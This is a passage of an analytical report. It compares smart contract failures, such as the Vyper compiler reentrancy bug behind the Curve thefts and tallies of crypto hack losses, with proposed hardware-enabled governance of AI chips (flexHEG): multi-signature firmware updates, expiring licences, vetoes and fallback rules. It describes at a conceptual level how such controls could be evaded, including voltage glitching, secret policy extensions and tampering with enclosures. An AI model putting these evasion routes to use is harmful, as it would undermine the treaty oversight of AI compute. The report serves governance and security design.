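The rules for a Bitcoin payment are about as simple as rules about money can be. The owner's key must sign the payment, and the payment must not send out more than it takes in. In 2010 someone used an integer overflow to get around the second rule.

In 2026 thieves got around the first by reconstructing the keys of people who used Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin keys. Firmware from 2021 had weakened the way the device generated seeds, the secret numbers from which it derives keys. iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses* (2026) links the fault to losses of $115 million. Bitcoin's nodes correctly accepted the thieves' signatures, because they were made with the right keys.

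Ronin's thieves could have emptied a bridge contract just as easily if its only rule had been "pay when five of the nine keys have signed".

### A correct lock that the compiler broke

Vyper is an Ethereum contract language designed primarily for simplicity, security and ease of auditing. It is narrower than Solidity in some ways. For example, programmers can't access a contract's storage directly, so the compiler decides where to put each record. Vyper also has a built-in lock against reentrancy. The programmer writes a named marker above each function that needs protection, and functions whose markers have the same name are supposed to share one lock.

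On 30 July 2023 thieves attacked several trading pools on the exchange Curve. The pools' source code used the lock correctly, but the compiler had given each function a separate lock. Suppose a pool has a withdrawal function and a deposit function, both marked with the same name:

| Event | Correct compiler | Faulty compiler |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's contract calls the withdrawal function | The function sets the shared lock | The function sets lock 1 |
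| The function pays the attacker, which runs the attacker's code | The records are out of date | The records are out of date |
| That code calls the withdrawal function again | The shared lock is set, so the call fails | Lock 1 is set, so the call fails |
| That code calls the deposit function | The shared lock is set, so the call fails | Lock 2 is open, so the call succeeds |

According to the Vyper team's post-mortem, the compiler's test suite had no test for calling one locked function from another. A test that called the same function twice would not have found the bug.

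The developers introduced the fault while correcting a different one. While they were reorganising the compiler in 2021, two parts of it calculated storage positions differently, so version 0.2.14 could put a lock in the same place as an ordinary record. In the code of Yearn, an investment service, one lock shared its position with the management fee. The developers withdrew that version and moved the locks in version 0.2.15, but they also dropped the lines that gave functions with the same lock name the same lock position.

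The compiler's developers corrected the fault four months later, in version 0.3.1, without realising how serious it was. In the first part of the correction, they described the problem as wasted storage and "not a semantic bug". The compiler's summary of its storage was misleading because it listed a single position for each lock name. Nobody warned the projects that had used the three faulty versions, and thieves exploited the fault 20 months after the correction.

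Behnke's *Explained* (2023) puts the Curve thefts at about $70 million, or $52 million after subtracting what friendly hackers rescued using the same fault. BlockSec's *Curve Incident* (2024) calls the source code "innocent". An auditor who read only the source could easily have approved it, whereas the verifiers of Ethereum's deposit contract had checked the compiled bytecode.

Vyper still let a payment run a stranger's code, and relied on a reentrancy lock to make this safe. The lock added to the trusted computing base, because Curve's customers now depended on the part of the compiler that assigned storage positions, on its tests, and on the developers' judgement about which fixes were urgent. If Vyper had not allowed such payments, the pools would not have needed a lock against them. Removing an instruction from a language can make its compiler simpler, whereas a new safety feature adds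 compiler code that may contain bugs.

### Losses by cause

The security firm Blockaid counted 212 thefts worth about $1.1 billion in the first half of 2026, a record number of thefts for a half-year. According to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026), faults in code caused nearly four out of five incidents, but misuse of privileged keys accounted for about $790 million of the losses. The four largest thefts totaled $707 million.

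Other firms report different totals for the same six months. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites 207 incidents and $972 million in losses from Immunefi, which runs bug bounties, and 87 incidents and $935 million from Quill Audits, which counted only decentralised finance. CertiK (2026) counted 344 incidents and $1.32 billion, including 63 cases of phishing.

The security firm Hacken counted 107 incidents in the third quarter, according to iProUP, while EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reports another count of 268. Their loss totals are much closer, at $1.18 billion and $1.28 billion, because a few large thefts account for most of the losses.

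Four of the tallies separate faults in code from other causes, though each defines them differently:

| Tally | Period | Share of incidents due to code | Share of losses due to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockaid | January to June 2026 | Nearly 80% | At most about 26% |
| CertiK | January to June 2026 | 59% | 12% |
| Hacken | July to September 2026 | 66% | 19% |
| Beyer | January 2022 to March 2026 | About 68% | About 50% |

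In all four, code caused most of the incidents but a smaller share of the losses. The exact percentages are less reliable because reclassifying one large theft can change them a lot.

The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026) describes Blockaid's largest category as attacks on keys, signing infrastructure and privileged access, which took 74% of the money. The KelpDAO theft fits that description, even though the thieves apparently never had the signing keys. Without KelpDAO, the category's share drops below half. CertiK says KelpDAO and Drift drove its $445 million total for "wallet compromise", but those two thefts add up to $576 million, so it must have put at least one of them in another category.

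Hacken attributes 77% of losses to outside suppliers, development tools and security fixes not installed in time. It attributes only $228 million to smart contracts. That figure can't include the $320 million loss at Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin, where someone exploited a fault to create about 4,000 coins with no bitcoin behind them. Counting Liquid and Coldcard as code faults would raise code's share of losses from 19% to 56%. People who described themselves as ethical hackers later returned $272 million to Liquid, so code's share of net losses would be different.

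Beyer groups stolen keys, deception, compromised suppliers and attacks on voting as "human-vector" causes, and the table lists everything else as code. The human-vector total for 2022 is $502 million, less than the $624 million Beyer gives for Ronin alone, so Ronin must be in another category, probably access control, even though Beyer describes it as a theft of keys. Moving Ronin to the human-vector group would raise that group's share of all losses from about 50% to 58%. But Beyer also counts Beanstalk as human-vector, though better voting rules in its code could have stopped the theft.

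The share of losses from human-vector causes also depends on the period. It was 17% in 2022, or 39% with Ronin included, and between 66% and 75% in each of the next three years. Leaving out Bybit alone would reduce the share for the whole period from 50% to 38%.

### Vulnerable contracts that nobody robbed

Most contracts that appear faulty never show up in these tallies. Perez and Livshits (2019), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, collected 23,327 Ethereum contracts that six automated analysers had flagged, then examined about 20 million of the contracts' transactions for signs of attack. They found that attackers had exploited at most 463 of the contracts (about 2%) and taken at most 8,487 of the 3.1 million ether at risk (0.27%).

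Even those figures are probably too high, because about 5,900 of the 8,487 ether came from a single Maker contract that its own developers attacked in June 2016 to confirm that it was vulnerable.

One reason for the low numbers is that the analysers raised many false alarms. Of the 774 contracts that Oyente and Securify both examined and at least one flagged for reentrancy, both flagged only 185. Another reason is that most of the flagged contracts were empty. Only about 2,000 held any ether, and ten of those held about 95% of it. Perez and Livshits managed to inspect five of the six richest and found that none could be exploited.

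The richest of these contracts was an Ethereum Foundation multisig from August 2015, which still held 649,493 ether in 2020. Oyente had flagged it for reentrancy, but only an owner could trigger the payment. The recovery contract from the DAO hard fork still held about 125,000 ether after four years. Ethereum's deposit contract also has fixed code and holds a great deal of money. All three ran on the same expressive virtual machine as The DAO.

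The sample Perez and Livshits studied did not include The DAO or the frozen Parity wallets. The DAO had 11.6 million ether at risk and lost 3.6 million, more than 400 times the total loss they found. Including it would have raised the share of at-risk ether that was stolen from 0.27% to about 25%. The study also measured only ether, so it left out thefts of tokens.

A contract can also escape theft by luck. Perez and Livshits found 48 identical contracts that had held 4,867 ether in total. Anyone could have taken the ether by sending a transaction that named their own address, but nobody did. Each contract usually passed its ether on within a minute.

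### Which contracts enter the record

To estimate how often contracts fail, researchers would also need to count the ones that didn't, and it isn't obvious how. *Vandal* (2018), which introduces another analyser, found 7.4 million contracts on Ethereum but only about 141,000 different programs. Parity's freeze counts as one failure or 587, depending on whether one counts programs or wallets. By 2020, Perez and Livshits had counted 15.5 million contracts, 97% of them with no ether. Including these empty contracts, which nobody had a reason to attack, would make contracts in general look very safe.

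Thieves also prefer rich targets, which may not be typical in other ways. *Vandal* found that more complex programs controlled more ether. Complex programs could therefore attract more thefts even if they were no more likely to have faults.

Suppose 1,000 simple contracts hold $1,000 each, 1,000 complex ones hold $1 million each, and 2% of each group has a fault. If each theft costs $5,000 in work, thieves might rob 20 complex contracts and no simple ones. Someone who looked only at the thefts would wrongly conclude that the simple contracts had better code. SCONE-bench's finding on complexity has a similar limit because it came only from exploited contracts.

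The same problem makes it hard to compare languages. Beyer found that 89% of thefts took place on Ethereum and BNB Chain, Binance's Ethereum-compatible network. Chains that use other languages may be safer, or they may hold too little money to interest thieves. Because of the Cetus theft on Sui, Beyer thinks the second explanation is at least partly right. Blockaid likewise says that the largest code exploits happen on Ethereum because the most valuable projects are there.

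Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) excludes small phishing losses and insider thefts that companies have kept secret. Neither usually involves a fault in a contract, so leaving them out overstates the share of losses caused by faulty code.

None of these tallies is a fair test of how far expressiveness explains the losses. A fair test would compare contracts that do the same job, hold similar sums and have been exposed to attack for equally long, but are written in more and less expressive languages.

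### What a restriction can save

Even if a language ruled out a fault completely, losses might fall by less than that fault used to cause, because thieves could switch to another method. Beyer's figures are consistent with this: reentrancy fell from about 6% of audit findings in 2022 to about 3% in 2025, while the share of losses due to human-vector causes rose. Better code may have led thieves to target the people who hold the keys. But the Bybit theft accounts for most of the 2025 losses, so the rise in the human-vector share may be due as much to that one theft.

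We therefore can't tell from the available evidence what percentage of losses a narrower language would prevent. We can be more confident about particular faults. If contracts can't run a stranger's code before they finish updating their records, the attack used on The DAO won't work against them, however skilled or rich the thief is. This assumes that the compiler and the nodes enforce the restriction correctly.

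How much usefulness a contract loses by being less expressive depends on what it is for. A multisig wallet has to count signatures and make payments, so Parity's customers would have given up little if their wallets' library had been unable to erase itself. But an exchange that can't call other people's token contracts may not be able to operate at all.

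## Updating treaty rules on AI chips

A narrower rule language would prevent some faults in a chip policy but not all, and AI will develop in ways that nobody can write rules for today. States that signed a treaty would therefore need a way to change the policy on chips already running in data centres. But such changes carry risks of their own, since Drift and Nomad both lost money through changes their own administrators had approved.

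FlexHEG's designers planned for updates from the start. *Memo* (2024), an early outline, lists regular broadcasts of new firmware, the low-level software that would contain the policy, and suggests controlling them with "multisignature contracts". *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main safeguards: approval by several parties, a deadline for installing updates and a permanent fallback. No one has yet implemented this procedure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and places the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip compute meters and hardware off-switches, at the research stage.

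### How a chip would check an update

A phone typically installs new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it with a secret key. Petrie and Aarne would extend this method by requiring signatures from at least k of n named parties before an update took effect, so that no single party could impose restrictions.

Suppose there are seven states and any five can approve an update. The guarantee processor stores each state's public key, which can check that state's signatures but can't create them. It handles an update in five steps:

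1. It calculates a hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes one of the signatures and looks up the signer. If the signer isn't one of the seven states, it ignores the signature.
3. If it has already counted that state, it ignores the signature, so a state that signs five times still counts once.
4. It uses the state's public key to check that the signature matches the hash.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the other signatures and accepts the update when it has counted five states.

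Nobody can collect signatures for one version and attach them to another, because the two versions have different hashes. The interim report adds that chip owners could compile the firmware themselves from published source code to confirm that the states had signed what they said they had. But a compiler fault like the one behind the Curve thefts could still go unnoticed, since the owners would probably use the same compiler.

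The check establishes who signed and what they signed, but not whether they understood it. Petrie and Aarne's sample code also puts no time limit on a signature. The Drift hack shows the risk. According to BlockSec, two of Drift's five signers approved harmful transactions, and Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reports that the attackers used the approvals weeks later.

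Four states might sign an update to a chip's rules, fail to get the required fifth signature, and drop the idea. Years later, a new government in the fifth state could sign, making the abandoned update valid. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have rollback protection, which blocks firmware with a lower version number than the device has already reached. This would block most abandoned updates, and an expiry date on each signature would block the rest.

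Raising k, the number of states that must sign an update, makes harmful updates harder to push through but useful ones easier to block. If five of seven states must sign, an attacker would have to deceive five of them or steal their signing keys, but any three could block a useful update. If all seven had to sign, a single state could block a repair.

### Easier approval for smaller changes

Petrie and Aarne suggest different voting thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole firmware might take a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a fixed range. For example, four of the seven states might be able to move a compute cap anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, while any other change would take six.

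This would make routine adjustments quicker without giving four states much power. It would also help the signers, since a new cap is easier to understand than a new program. At worst, a mistake by the signers could set the cap at one end of the range.

An update could also change the approval rules, including who may approve later updates and how many signatures those updates need. Dalrymple wants this so that one state or a small group could start the scheme and others could join later, without anyone having to make new chips.

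Changes of this kind need the highest threshold. If four states could rewrite the list of approvers, they could remove the other three and then approve whatever they liked, which would defeat the supermajority rule for firmware. KelpDAO's bridge had this weakness, because a single key was enough to cut the number of required verifiers from two to one.

### Licences that force an update

A signed update has no effect until somebody installs it. If a device only issues certificates, updates can be left to its owner, because each certificate shows which rules the device was following. But if the device enforces a treaty, an owner who dislikes the new rules could refuse to install them. The authorities can't rely on a stop signal either, because the owner controls what data reaches the chip. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable off-switch is a permission that expires.

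Petrie and Aarne propose licences that last for a set time and specify a minimum firmware version. A chip stops working if its licence has expired or its firmware is older than that minimum.

Say a chip is running version 7 under a licence that ends on 1 March. On 10 January the states approve version 8, which corrects a fault, and from then on every new licence requires version 8. The owner can keep using version 7 until 1 March. After that, the chip won't run until the owner installs version 8.

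The chip doesn't need an internet connection to receive a licence. Staff could carry licences into the building, or the data centre could receive them through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out. Shorter licence periods would bring new rules into force sooner but would make more work for operators.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a treaty might use these tools. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would put their public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. All of them would have to sign every new policy. Each policy would expire after a set period, such as three months, which the device would track with an internal clock.

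They suggest that the earliest policies last about one month, so that the states could correct newly discovered bugs quickly. Later policies could last longer as the firmware became more reliable. The states might have to shorten the duration again if AI changed so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

### How long a fault would last

The flexHEG reports give no estimate of how long chips might keep running a faulty policy, but their figures are enough for a rough one. The arithmetic here is this report's own, as is the assumption that states would take 14 days to agree on a repair.

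Suppose somebody reports a fault on day 0, the states sign the repair on day 14, and licences last 90 days. A chip that renewed its licence just before the states signed can run the faulty policy until day 104. Another chip's licence may run out on day 15. If renewals are spread evenly, the average chip has 45 days left on its licence when the states sign, so it runs the faulty policy until day 59.

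| Licence length | Longest and average exposure if states agree in 14 days | Longest and average exposure if states agree in 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 and 59 days | 92 and 47 days |
| 30 days | 44 and 29 days | 32 and 17 days |
| 10 minutes | About 14 days for every chip | About 2 days for every chip |

With 90-day licences, reducing the diplomatic talks from 14 days to 2 shortens the average exposure by only a fifth. Cutting the licences to 30 days while leaving the talks at 14 shortens it by half.

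In the bottom row, which corresponds to Dalrymple's ten-minute updates, reaching agreement takes more than 99.9% of the total time. The lending service Compound had a similar problem in 2021, when its own rules delayed the repair of a faulty update by about a week.

Ten-minute updates would therefore be useful in an emergency only if the states had agreed beforehand who could act for them. They might let a small group lower the compute cap within a fixed range for a few days while everybody else negotiated a permanent fix. This would be like the pause function in a smart contract, and the group's keys would become an obvious target for attackers.

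Very short licences are also risky. If every chip needed a new licence every ten minutes, an outage at the service issuing them could halt all the chips within ten minutes. With 90-day licences, the operators would usually have weeks to restore the service before most chips stopped.

The averages in the table assume that owners wait until their licences run out, but whether they would wait depends on the fault. If the policy wrongly blocked honest work, owners would install the repair on the day it came out. If it failed to block something the treaty forbids, an owner who wanted to do that thing would have good reason to wait. Faults of this second kind matter most to a treaty, and for them the longest exposure is a better guide than the average.

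Slow renewal also slows the spread of a bad update. Nomad's faulty update applied to the whole bridge as soon as it took effect. With 90-day licences and evenly spread renewals, only about 11% of chips would have to install a new version within ten days of its release. If early users found a serious fault, the states could stop requiring that version in new licences.

Chips that had already installed it would be harder to deal with, since rollback protection stops them from returning to the previous version. The states would have to give the old code a higher version number and sign it again.

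### When the approvers disagree

A repair could take much longer than 14 days, because under Aarne and Petrie's basic design any approver can veto it. They accept this because a veto helps ensure that new rules respond to dangers everybody recognises, and because it protects each state from the others. Without a veto, a majority could approve a policy that slowed the type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology.

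The drawback is that the rules can be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept. Adding approvers also slows agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting smaller states act together as a single approver, which would give them a say without adding dozens of vetoes.

States could vote instead, but powerful ones would probably bargain for enough votes to block changes alone. If a new policy needed 67 votes out of 100, a state with 34 could block it. Aarne and Petrie think a major state might accept fewer votes if it didn't know whether it would later be in the minority.

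Vetoes are more dangerous when policies have expiry dates. If the states couldn't agree on the next policy, every chip under the treaty would lock down, so one state could demand concessions in return for its signature. The basic design therefore lets some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current policy.

Aarne and Petrie see problems with both low and high signature thresholds for extending a policy. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly approve a stricter policy and secretly extend the old one for some of its own chips, which could not detect that a newer policy existed. If the threshold were high, a few states could block an extension and make demands. With three approvers and a threshold of two, any two could block an extension and make demands of the third.

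They offer three partial remedies for secret extensions:

- The treaty could require a large fraction of approvers to sign an extension, which brings back the danger of a blocking group.
- Chips could prove to other states which version they were running. This would not account for chips that a state claimed to have lost.
- Each state could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbered everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting policies. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

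Extending a policy keeps the chips running but also preserves any fault in it. If one approver discovers a fault that frees its own chips from the rules, it can withhold its signature when the other states try to fix the policy. Those states can then either keep extending a policy that binds only them or let it expire, which disables their own chips.

No single opponent could have blocked The DAO's hard fork like this. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of being trapped this way could make enforced policies unacceptable to many important states.

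They use a simple model to estimate when a state would break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If d is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the probability that the first side to break the agreement would otherwise win, then breaking it is worth

W × (1 − d) × p

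and a state gains by breaking the agreement only if this is more than 1. With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, p would have to exceed 74%. If winning is worth 2 instead, p needs to be only 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win.

A fault that one side could exploit for months while blocking its repair would raise p. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported what they did, because a state that caught another cheating could respond immediately. But every state would then have unrestricted chips ready for a race, so the agreement could collapse suddenly.

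Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should go ahead only if all the major powers consent. The veto would be easier to accept if a failed negotiation stopped only research, while chips that run finished models for hospitals or banks kept working under a simpler set of rules.

### A fallback that nobody can revoke

Those simpler rules could be the baseline ruleset that a device reverts to when its policy expires. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of work that the baseline might always allow. One is any computation on a small cluster of chips with a slow connection to the outside world, since it couldn't take part in a huge training run. The other is a list of approved jobs, such as running a particular model that the authorities had judged safe.

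Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. If the baseline allowed most everyday uses, the treaty might not need extensions, and states might worry less about being outvoted. They still doubt that a major state would accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely.

The baseline is hard to set. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline would leave the treaty little to control, while a very strict one would be almost the same as having no baseline. Permanently approving a model is also risky, because people may not discover how dangerous the model is until long after its release.

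Like the library that 587 Parity wallets depended on, the baseline would be a single piece of fixed code that many devices rely on. Petrie and Aarne concede that if an irrevocable fallback had a security flaw, nobody could patch it without the users' cooperation.

Unlike Parity's customers, chip owners could choose to install a repair. They presumably would if the baseline had locked them out by mistake, but might not if it allowed too much. So the greatest danger is a baseline that is accidentally too permissive.

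This is a reason to keep the baseline very short and to prove it correct, as Runtime Verification did with Ethereum's deposit contract. But even the rule about small clusters requires more than a single comparison, because the device has to establish how many chips it is connected to and how much data can leave the group. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG, which would have to depend on extensions instead. The chips would then lock down if the states failed to agree on an extension.

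### Promises about future rules

A baseline limits what the authorities can take away. Owners may also want a promise that the authorities can never add certain rules, such as one that makes chips report to a government.

Dalrymple's specification calls for such promises, but they are hard to write. A ban on all outgoing messages would also stop chips from exchanging the logs they need for a compute cap. A ban on messages to governments would be too narrow, because a policy could still require a licence that the government issues only to owners who send it a report themselves. Petrie and colleagues say that terms like "backdoor" and "kill switch" are equally hard to define, and Aarne and Petrie have the same doubt about a promise not to favour particular states.

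An expressive rule language makes this harder. Firmware can enforce the promise "the cap will never go below 10^25" with a single comparison if the policy is just one number. But if a policy can be any program, the firmware has to predict what that program would do, the same difficulty that undermined the 2016 soft fork. Petrie and colleagues add that the states with the power to make the rules might not want to restrict themselves, even if the technology allowed it.

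A ratchet is a simpler promise, under which rules can only become looser. (In the 2024 interim report, "ratchet" refers to the opposite danger, that forced updates would make the rules steadily more intrusive.) Aarne and Petrie note that the states could create a ratchet just by leaving updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom.

In one proposed scenario, states use programmable rules for AI chips after a serious AI incident, when everybody agrees that the danger is real but nobody knows how large it is. The first policy would ban every computing job above a moderate size. The states would then add exceptions as they learned which kinds of work were safe. Progress in algorithms could undermine this approach, because jobs below the original limit might become dangerous.

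Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a ratchet can't force anyone to install a security repair. A repair that closes a loophole takes away something owners could do before, so it counts as a tighter rule. They suggest pressuring owners indirectly, by setting chips with newer firmware not to share advanced models with any chip that can't prove it has a recent version. An owner could keep the old firmware but would lose access to the latest models.

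For early versions of flexHEG, Petrie and colleagues conclude that having no forced updates is probably the best way to protect owners. The devices would verify what their owners did. They might also let owners lock in a set of rules of their choice for a fixed time, and other parties could check that they had done so.

For example, two states might each lock in a compute cap for 12 months and promise to renew it whenever three months remained. If one failed to renew, the other would have three months' warning before the cap lapsed. But an owner couldn't cancel a commitment early, so a fault in the locked rules might last up to a year.

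## Where chips differ from contracts

A flaw that stays open for a year would be fatal to most smart contracts, because a thief needs only one transaction to exploit it. A compute cap might still work despite such a flaw, because exceeding the cap takes months of computing on thousands of chips. But chips also have weaknesses that contracts don't. Their owners can physically open them, and nobody knows how to write an exact rule against dangerous AI.

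### What cheating pays

A thief who exploits a contract has the money within seconds, while someone who gets around a compute cap can only then start a long training run. At 10^15 operations a second, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so freeing a single device from the rule achieves almost nothing. Ten thousand chips would need about 116 days, even running nonstop.

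*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, because their size and length give whistleblowers, power meters and intelligence agencies a chance to detect them. Petrie and Aarne add that inspectors could keep the devices' old usage logs and scan them again whenever the checking software improved. A developer who fooled the current software could therefore still be caught later.

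The delay gives less protection against some other attacks. A thief might need only one compromised device to steal a finished model. A firmware flaw could also affect every device that runs it, so a state could prepare in secret and then remove the limits on all its chips at once. Baker and colleagues point out that developers need less computation over time to reach the same capability, which will shorten the training run that inspectors have to catch. So this difference favours chips, but probably by less each year.

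### Who holds the device

Anyone in the world can attack a contract, but usually only by sending it transactions. Thousands of nodes run the same code, so a thief who tampers with their own computer only makes its results differ from those of the other nodes. A chip policy runs on a device in the building of the person it restricts, and other machines don't normally repeat its work.

Correct code is not enough to secure a chip, because an attacker can interfere with the hardware that runs it. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack called voltage glitching. When a chip starts up, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature. The attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the power supply at the exact moment of the check, which can make the chip accept an invalid signature. Designers can have the chip repeat the check, or fit three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and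 follow whatever two of them agree on.

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on whether the owner minds getting caught. A company secretly breaking domestic law would have to involve few employees and explain away any missing devices, so a seal that reveals tampering might deter it. A state that openly abandoned a treaty would not care about seals and could assign thousands of experts to break into the devices. The enclosure would then have to disable the chip before the experts reached it. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

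The biggest disadvantage of chips is probably that attackers can get physical access to them. The history of smart contracts provides very little evidence about this risk, because almost none of the thefts required anyone to open a machine.

### What can be undone

Ethereum's participants returned The DAO's ether by agreeing on new balances, but an agreement cannot undo a model's training. Once a developer has copied the weights to an ordinary disk, a corrected policy cannot erase them, though it can stop the next training run. The policy could also forbid running the model, but the developer might still have older chips with no guarantee processor.

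The nearest substitute for a fork is a delay before the harm becomes final, like the 27 days during which The DAO's thief couldn't withdraw the ether. Dalrymple's proposal to encrypt a model's weights until the model passes its tests would have a similar effect. If somebody found a fault in the compute cap during training, the weights would still be locked inside the devices. This wouldn't help if the fault were in the encryption or the tests.

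### Writing the rule

A program can check whether a smart contract owes more than it holds by adding up balances. A treaty would aim to prevent dangerous AI development, which no program can measure directly. Aarne and Petrie write that a fully automatic rule would have to determine whether any given computation was dangerous, using only technical information available to the chip. They suspect that this may not be entirely feasible, partly because the harm often comes from what people do with the results. They suggest that the rules ban only certain kinds of training outright and that developers share test results for other powerful models.

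Negotiators can also replace the word "dangerous" with a number of operations, but they still have to decide which operations count towards which model. Petrie and Aarne would count every operation, on any device, that could have influenced the output. This would prevent a developer from claiming that most of a data centre was serving customers when all of it was training one model.

The devices pass logs of these operations to one another along with their data, but a device may keep working while it sends. Suppose it has performed 2,000 operations when it begins a long transmission, so the log it sends records 2,000 operations. It then performs another 500, which affect the end of the transmission. The receiver therefore counts 2,000 when the true figure is 2,500. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would have the device declare 2,500 in advance and stop sending if it exceeded that number.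 It would also hold back incoming data until the transmission ended, so that other devices' work couldn't affect the transmission without being counted.

Even an accurate count can be too high for the treaty's purpose. Suppose one cluster has performed 9 × 10^25 operations and sends a line of text to another cluster, which has performed 2 × 10^25. The second cluster's log now totals 1.1 × 10^26. A cap of 10^26 would stop the second cluster's work, even if the text had no effect on that work.

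The count can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may miss work on messages that are never sent, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. If 1,000 devices each perform 10^18 operations on a hard problem and only the successful one sends its answer, the count for the training run that uses the answer includes only 10^18 of the up to 10^21 operations it took to find it.

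Outside data is even harder. An auditor who approved it would check samples to confirm that people had produced it, but the chip can't verify that they did. Waiting several months instead would make a chatbot useless, because its customers' questions are outside data too. Petrie and Aarne would therefore let in small amounts without an explanation and log the total, but somebody has to decide what counts as small. At 1 gigabyte a day, a developer could bring in 90 gigabytes in three months, enough for a model with 45 billion weights at two bytes each.

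A formal proof could show that the device followed all these rules, but not that the rules were good. As Baker and colleagues note, confirming that a model took fewer than X operations to train doesn't show whether X was the right limit. Some contracts have this problem too, since nobody can easily define a fair price for Balancer's trades. But contract designers can often choose a job that has an exact rule, which treaty negotiators mostly can't do.

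### A rule that nobody has attacked yet

An Ethereum Foundation wallet from 2015 still held about 649,000 ether five years later. That is good evidence that the wallet was sound, since anyone who knew how to empty it had a strong reason to do so, but a new chip policy would have no such evidence.

Similar hardware has a discouraging security record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security features in 2024. They also found that chip companies rarely offered more than $100,000 for reports of even the most serious hardware flaws, and that Nvidia had no public bounty programme. Security has improved somewhat elsewhere. People used to break the startup protection on iPhones routinely, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't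 been updated for years.

Ten years without an incident would be weaker evidence of security for a chip's rules than for a contract's. A thief who exploits a contract reveals the flaw to everyone watching the blockchain, but a state that found a way around the restrictions on its own chips would have good reason to keep the method secret until it needed it.

Designers could still gather some evidence beforehand by paying large bounties and hiring people to attack the devices. Petrie and Aarne recommend such tests and suggest developing the automatic checks as software on existing chips. Outsiders could then attack the code before a treaty depended on it, although this would reveal little about the security of the final enclosure.

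### When lawful work stops

A faulty policy could also lock chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. Petrie and Aarne say false alarms should be rare, but a rate that seems low for one device may be too high for a cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about nine times a day. If each of those chips wrongly locked once a year, the cluster would have another 44 interruptions a day.

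Developers can usually replace a failed chip and continue from a saved copy of the model. They could do neither if a faulty policy locked every chip at every site, much as one missing library froze 587 Parity wallets. A developer might also be reluctant to report such a false alarm if doing so would reveal the secret project that triggered it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead submit a small, harmless job that causes the same error.

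Extra processors can make lock-downs more or less likely. A device that has three and follows the majority can keep working if one fails. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a device with two processors, one from each of two rival blocs, that locks down if the processors disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but either could shut down the other's chips by building a hidden fault into its own processor that made it give wrong answers.

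If a faulty policy locked chips, fixing it would normally bring them back, with only time lost. A false tamper alarm could do permanent damage, because some proposed enclosures destroy the chip when they detect a break-in. By contrast, a hard fork could still release the ether frozen in Parity's wallets if Ethereum's participants agreed to it.

Lock-down is therefore a more serious danger for chips than for most contracts. Safeguards that make it hard for a chip's owner to evade a policy also make it hard for the owner to escape a policy that is wrong.

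### The case for general-purpose logic

Despite these risks, the designers of flexHEG want guarantee processors that can run any kind of rule. Their best argument is that AI changes faster than hardware. Petrie and Aarne observe that from 2020 to 2024, frontier development consisted mainly of huge training runs on text. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models then achieved better results partly by doing more computation while answering. A chip that could only cap training could not have limited this, and replacing it might have taken years.

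Parity's customers had a similar problem when their wallets couldn't switch to another library. Thefts such as those from The DAO and GMX are the evidence against general-purpose logic, because it gave programmers so much freedom that they didn't foresee how parts of the code would interact.

The hardware and the policy language don't need to be equally expressive. Petrie and Aarne describe a framework in which developers can use the AI chip only through a fixed set of functions. If no function supports a forbidden kind of job, the device doesn't have to detect that kind of job, so it can't misclassify a lawful job as forbidden. However, developers would have to adapt their work to the framework.

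They also suggest describing jobs with a library of predefined operations, which is practical because AI chips perform only a limited range of calculations. The device could log each operation as it happens and check the log against the rules, rather than predict what a program will do. States could add operations to the library through a firmware update.

A general-purpose processor with a narrow policy language seems the better choice. It can still respond to new kinds of AI, but anyone who wants to add a new power has to propose it openly. With a full programming language, that power is available to every policy from the start, even if no one has thought about it.

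### What HACMS demonstrated

Dalrymple is more optimistic about complex code. He says HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the US military's research agency ran from 2013 to 2017, showed that people can write software "completely free of exploitable bugs". If so, a policy could be expressive without being dangerous.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe what the researchers did. At the start, professional hackers had six weeks to study a small drone and several other vehicles, and found serious flaws in all of them. They could take control of the drone in flight. The researchers then rewrote most of its software, much of it in Ivory, a language that deliberately can't express every possible program. They proved three main properties:

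- The software could not make memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data.
- The drone would ignore any message that was malformed or didn't come from an authorised sender.
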